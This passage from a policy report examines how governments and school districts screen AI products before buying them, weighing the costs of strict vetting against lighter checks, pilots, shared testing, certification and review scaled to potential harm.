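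Small school districts may have nobody to run that test. Carol Birks, the superintendent of a large district in Allentown, Pennsylvania, told Sequeira that individual districts bear the entire burden of these decisions. The software company Instructure found that districts had access to an average of 3,001 digital tools. At two hours each, reviewing them all would take about 6,000 hours, or three employees working full time for a year. But students and educators used only four on average, so a district could review those first and block the rest until somebody asks for them. Chicago's schools have done part of this by blocking unapproved AI products from their network, although students can still reach them on their phones.

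Even a buyer who follows every rule may not know what result is good enough. The federal memos, the GSA clause, the EU Act and the school proposal all call for some measure of performance, but none sets a passing score. A detector that falsely flags 5 percent of visitors could have paperwork as complete as one that falsely flags 0.5 percent. One passing score can't suit every product, so the rules could instead require each buyer to write down its own before the test and publish it with the result.

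### The case for lighter checks

Many startups and some buyers think too much screening is a greater danger than too little. A requirement for three years of audited accounts excludes every two-year-old company, however good its product, but Deloitte and FAST can meet it, and their systems harmed thousands of people in Tennessee and Michigan. On this view, financial tests mostly reward age and size. They would have kept AllHere out of Los Angeles, but they would also exclude a new company with a better chatbot.

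Paperwork also costs a small company more in proportion to its sales. The European Commission estimates that compliance costs between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026). A startup whose first customer pays €80,000 would spend roughly 30 to 50 percent of that income on compliance. An established vendor with 40 such customers would spend roughly €600 to €1,000 per customer. Required insurance may also take a large share of a young company's revenue. If the startup doesn't bid, the agency may pay more for an older product without learning what the startup could have offered.

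Long reviews create another problem when the technology improves quickly. New York replaced the model behind its MyCity chatbot within a year of launch, so a city that spent 18 months on screening could easily approve an outdated version. Staff may also turn to free chatbot accounts, which take two minutes to open, instead of waiting for the review. The agency would then have staff using a product it hasn't screened and has no contract for.

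Small purchases can also produce better evidence than forms. The school system in Sumner County, Tennessee, wanted to raise middle-school reading scores and tried an AI literacy tool called Coursemojo in one sixth-grade classroom for five days. Sequeira reports that it then expanded the trial to half of its sixth-grade classrooms and still uses the tool. If the product had failed in the first week, the district would have lost very little. The Open Contracting Partnership describes a larger success at the federal agency that runs Medicare, which asked companies to compete on results instead of prescribing a solution. One tool cut the time to create a support ticket from 20 minutes to one, and another saves the agency about $3 million a month.

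Suppose 40 percent of the products on offer work, and heavy screening raises an agency's chance of picking one that works to 60 percent. An agency that instead pilots three products without screening has a 78 percent chance that at least one works (1 − 0.6³). If the pilots reliably show which products work, the agency is more likely to end up with a working product from three cheap pilots than from one expensive review.

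The argument is weakest on that condition. A five-day classroom trial can show whether students can use a reading tool, and a six-month trial might show whether it helps them. A short pilot would reveal little about the guns a scanner misses. A pilot of a system like MiDAS could have cost people their tax refunds before anyone noticed the errors. Small purchases also tend to grow through amendments made without competitive bidding, as happened in Berkeley.

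### What is known about small firms' access

US law sets a goal of awarding small businesses at least 23 percent of the value of federal prime contracts. The goal doesn't distinguish a two-year-old AI company from a 40-year-old plumbing firm, so meeting it would reveal little about startups.

Recent federal AI deals suggest that small companies have been slow to win them. Under a program called OneGov, GSA negotiates prices directly with software makers for the whole government. Its first direct contract with a small business, a Maryland firm, came only in October 2026 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). That was 13 months after GSA announced its deal for xAI's Grok. xAI was only two years old at the time, so its age had not prevented a deal, but it also had far more money than most startups. Small firms can also sell to agencies through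 resellers and other contracts, so OneGov is a poor measure of their total sales.

Industry groups say the new rules will make access harder. The Alliance for Digital Innovation welcomed many of GSA's changes to its clause but told Will that parts of it could still hamper technology companies. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had asked for a gradual introduction and lighter compliance burdens. Both represent companies that would benefit from fewer obligations, and neither complaint includes a count of firms that stopped bidding.

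European lawmakers have accepted part of the criticism. The 2026 amendment simplifies some obligations for smaller organisations, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo says she thinks the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. If she is right, startups will face much the same costs in December 2027 as they would have in August 2026.

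AllHere and Banjo both won contracts worth millions, so purchasing rules don't keep all startups out. They may keep out the wrong ones, since scoring written proposals rewards companies that write well. Agencies could learn more by contacting every company that downloaded a request for proposals but did not bid, and asking which requirement deterred it. They could sensibly drop any requirement that many good companies cite and that no evaluator has ever used to reject a bad one.

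### Shared tests, certificates and checks scaled to harm

Agencies can reduce the burden on startups without giving up testing, mainly by sharing the tests. A $30,000 accuracy test makes no sense for one agency buying a $40,000 subscription. If 50 agencies split the cost, each pays $600, and the vendor answers one set of questions instead of 50. Each agency would still have to test the product on some of its own cases.

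California's schools already share privacy checks this way. Vendors sign a standard agreement on student data, and any district can search a database to see who has signed, according to Sequeira. Adding test results to such a database would be harder, since someone would have to pay for the tests and keep them current. But it would help the smallest districts most, because they could use results from tests they can't afford to run themselves.

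M-25-22 directed GSA to build an online collection of contract language and other purchasing resources, but only for executive-branch agencies, so local buyers can't use it. Officials at four large agencies, including GSA, told GAO that they weren't ready to contribute lessons because their policies did not require them to collect any. All four agreed to change those policies. Opening the collection to states and school districts would cost little, at least for material that contains no trade secrets.

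Third-party certification shifts the work to a specialist, who tests the product once for many buyers. For a startup, a respected certificate could substitute for the long track record it lacks. But the vendor usually pays the certifier and can choose a lenient one. A certificate also goes out of date when the product changes. To be useful, it should state the version, the date, and the number of cases tested and errors found, and the buyer should be able to confirm it with the certifier. Federal agencies already need a security approval, called an authorization to operate, before they put an AI system into service. That approval doesn't show whether the system's answers are right, so agencies should not treat it as a certificate of accuracy.

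Agencies can best answer the startups' complaint by scaling checks to possible harm instead of price. Price thresholds require a full review of a $200,000 tool that sorts internal post, even though staff can quickly correct its mistakes. They require no review of a free tool that summarises interviews about child abuse, which could leave out an important statement. An agency could instead base the level of review on how a mistake would affect people and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it.

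Financial checks can follow the same principle. If an agency could replace a product within a week, it hardly matters whether the startup has six months of cash or two years, as long as the agency keeps its data and pays in arrears. Cash reserves matter much more if the product will run a benefits system. The agency can then ask for early warning of a cash shortage and arrange for someone else to take over the system if necessary, without requiring a minimum company age or revenue. A startup that is honest about its finances stays in the competition, though it may get a smaller contract at first.

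Rules can also limit a young company's risk. If the government ends a contract for cause, the GSA clause caps the contractor's liability for the cost of decommissioning the system at 25 percent of the affected order. On a $1 million order, the contractor would owe at most $250,000. A small firm can plan for a known maximum, or try to insure against it, more easily than an unlimited liability. The government pays the rest, which is worth it to attract more bidders on low-risk work but not on a system that people depend on for income.

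Scaling by harm requires someone to judge the harm correctly. Staff may describe a chatbot as a drafting aid and use it six months later to decide cases. The agency should therefore approve a particular use, not the product in general, and review the approval when the use changes.

### Whether any rule has reduced failures

No rule or guide covered here has been shown to reduce failed AI purchases. Johnson and colleagues found very little research on whether purchasing guidance helps government employees in practice, let alone whether it prevents harm. Much of the guidance and rulemaking is also too new to judge. The 44 federal contracts and agreements that GAO analysed date from before M-25-22, so GAO's findings can't show whether the memo works. The GSA clause has been mandatory for less than two months, and the EU's high-risk duties won't begin for another year.

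Canada's directive dates from 2019 and has a longer record. But in their published impact assessments, departments describe the risks they expect, not how often their systems later went wrong. A study would need to compare those predictions with appeals, complaints and corrected decisions, and compare the systems with similar ones outside the directive.

The evidence for lighter checks is no better. Sumner County's decision to keep Coursemojo shows that officials were satisfied with the tool, but it doesn't show that the tool raised reading scores. The district put it in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. If the district had chosen those classrooms by lottery and compared the two groups' scores at the end of the year, other districts would have had some evidence of whether the tool works.

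Governments could test their rules in the same way. Contractors wanted GSA to introduce its clause gradually. GSA could have randomly split its lower-risk contracts into two groups, applied the clause to one group a year earlier, and compared how many products failed and how many small firms bid in each group.
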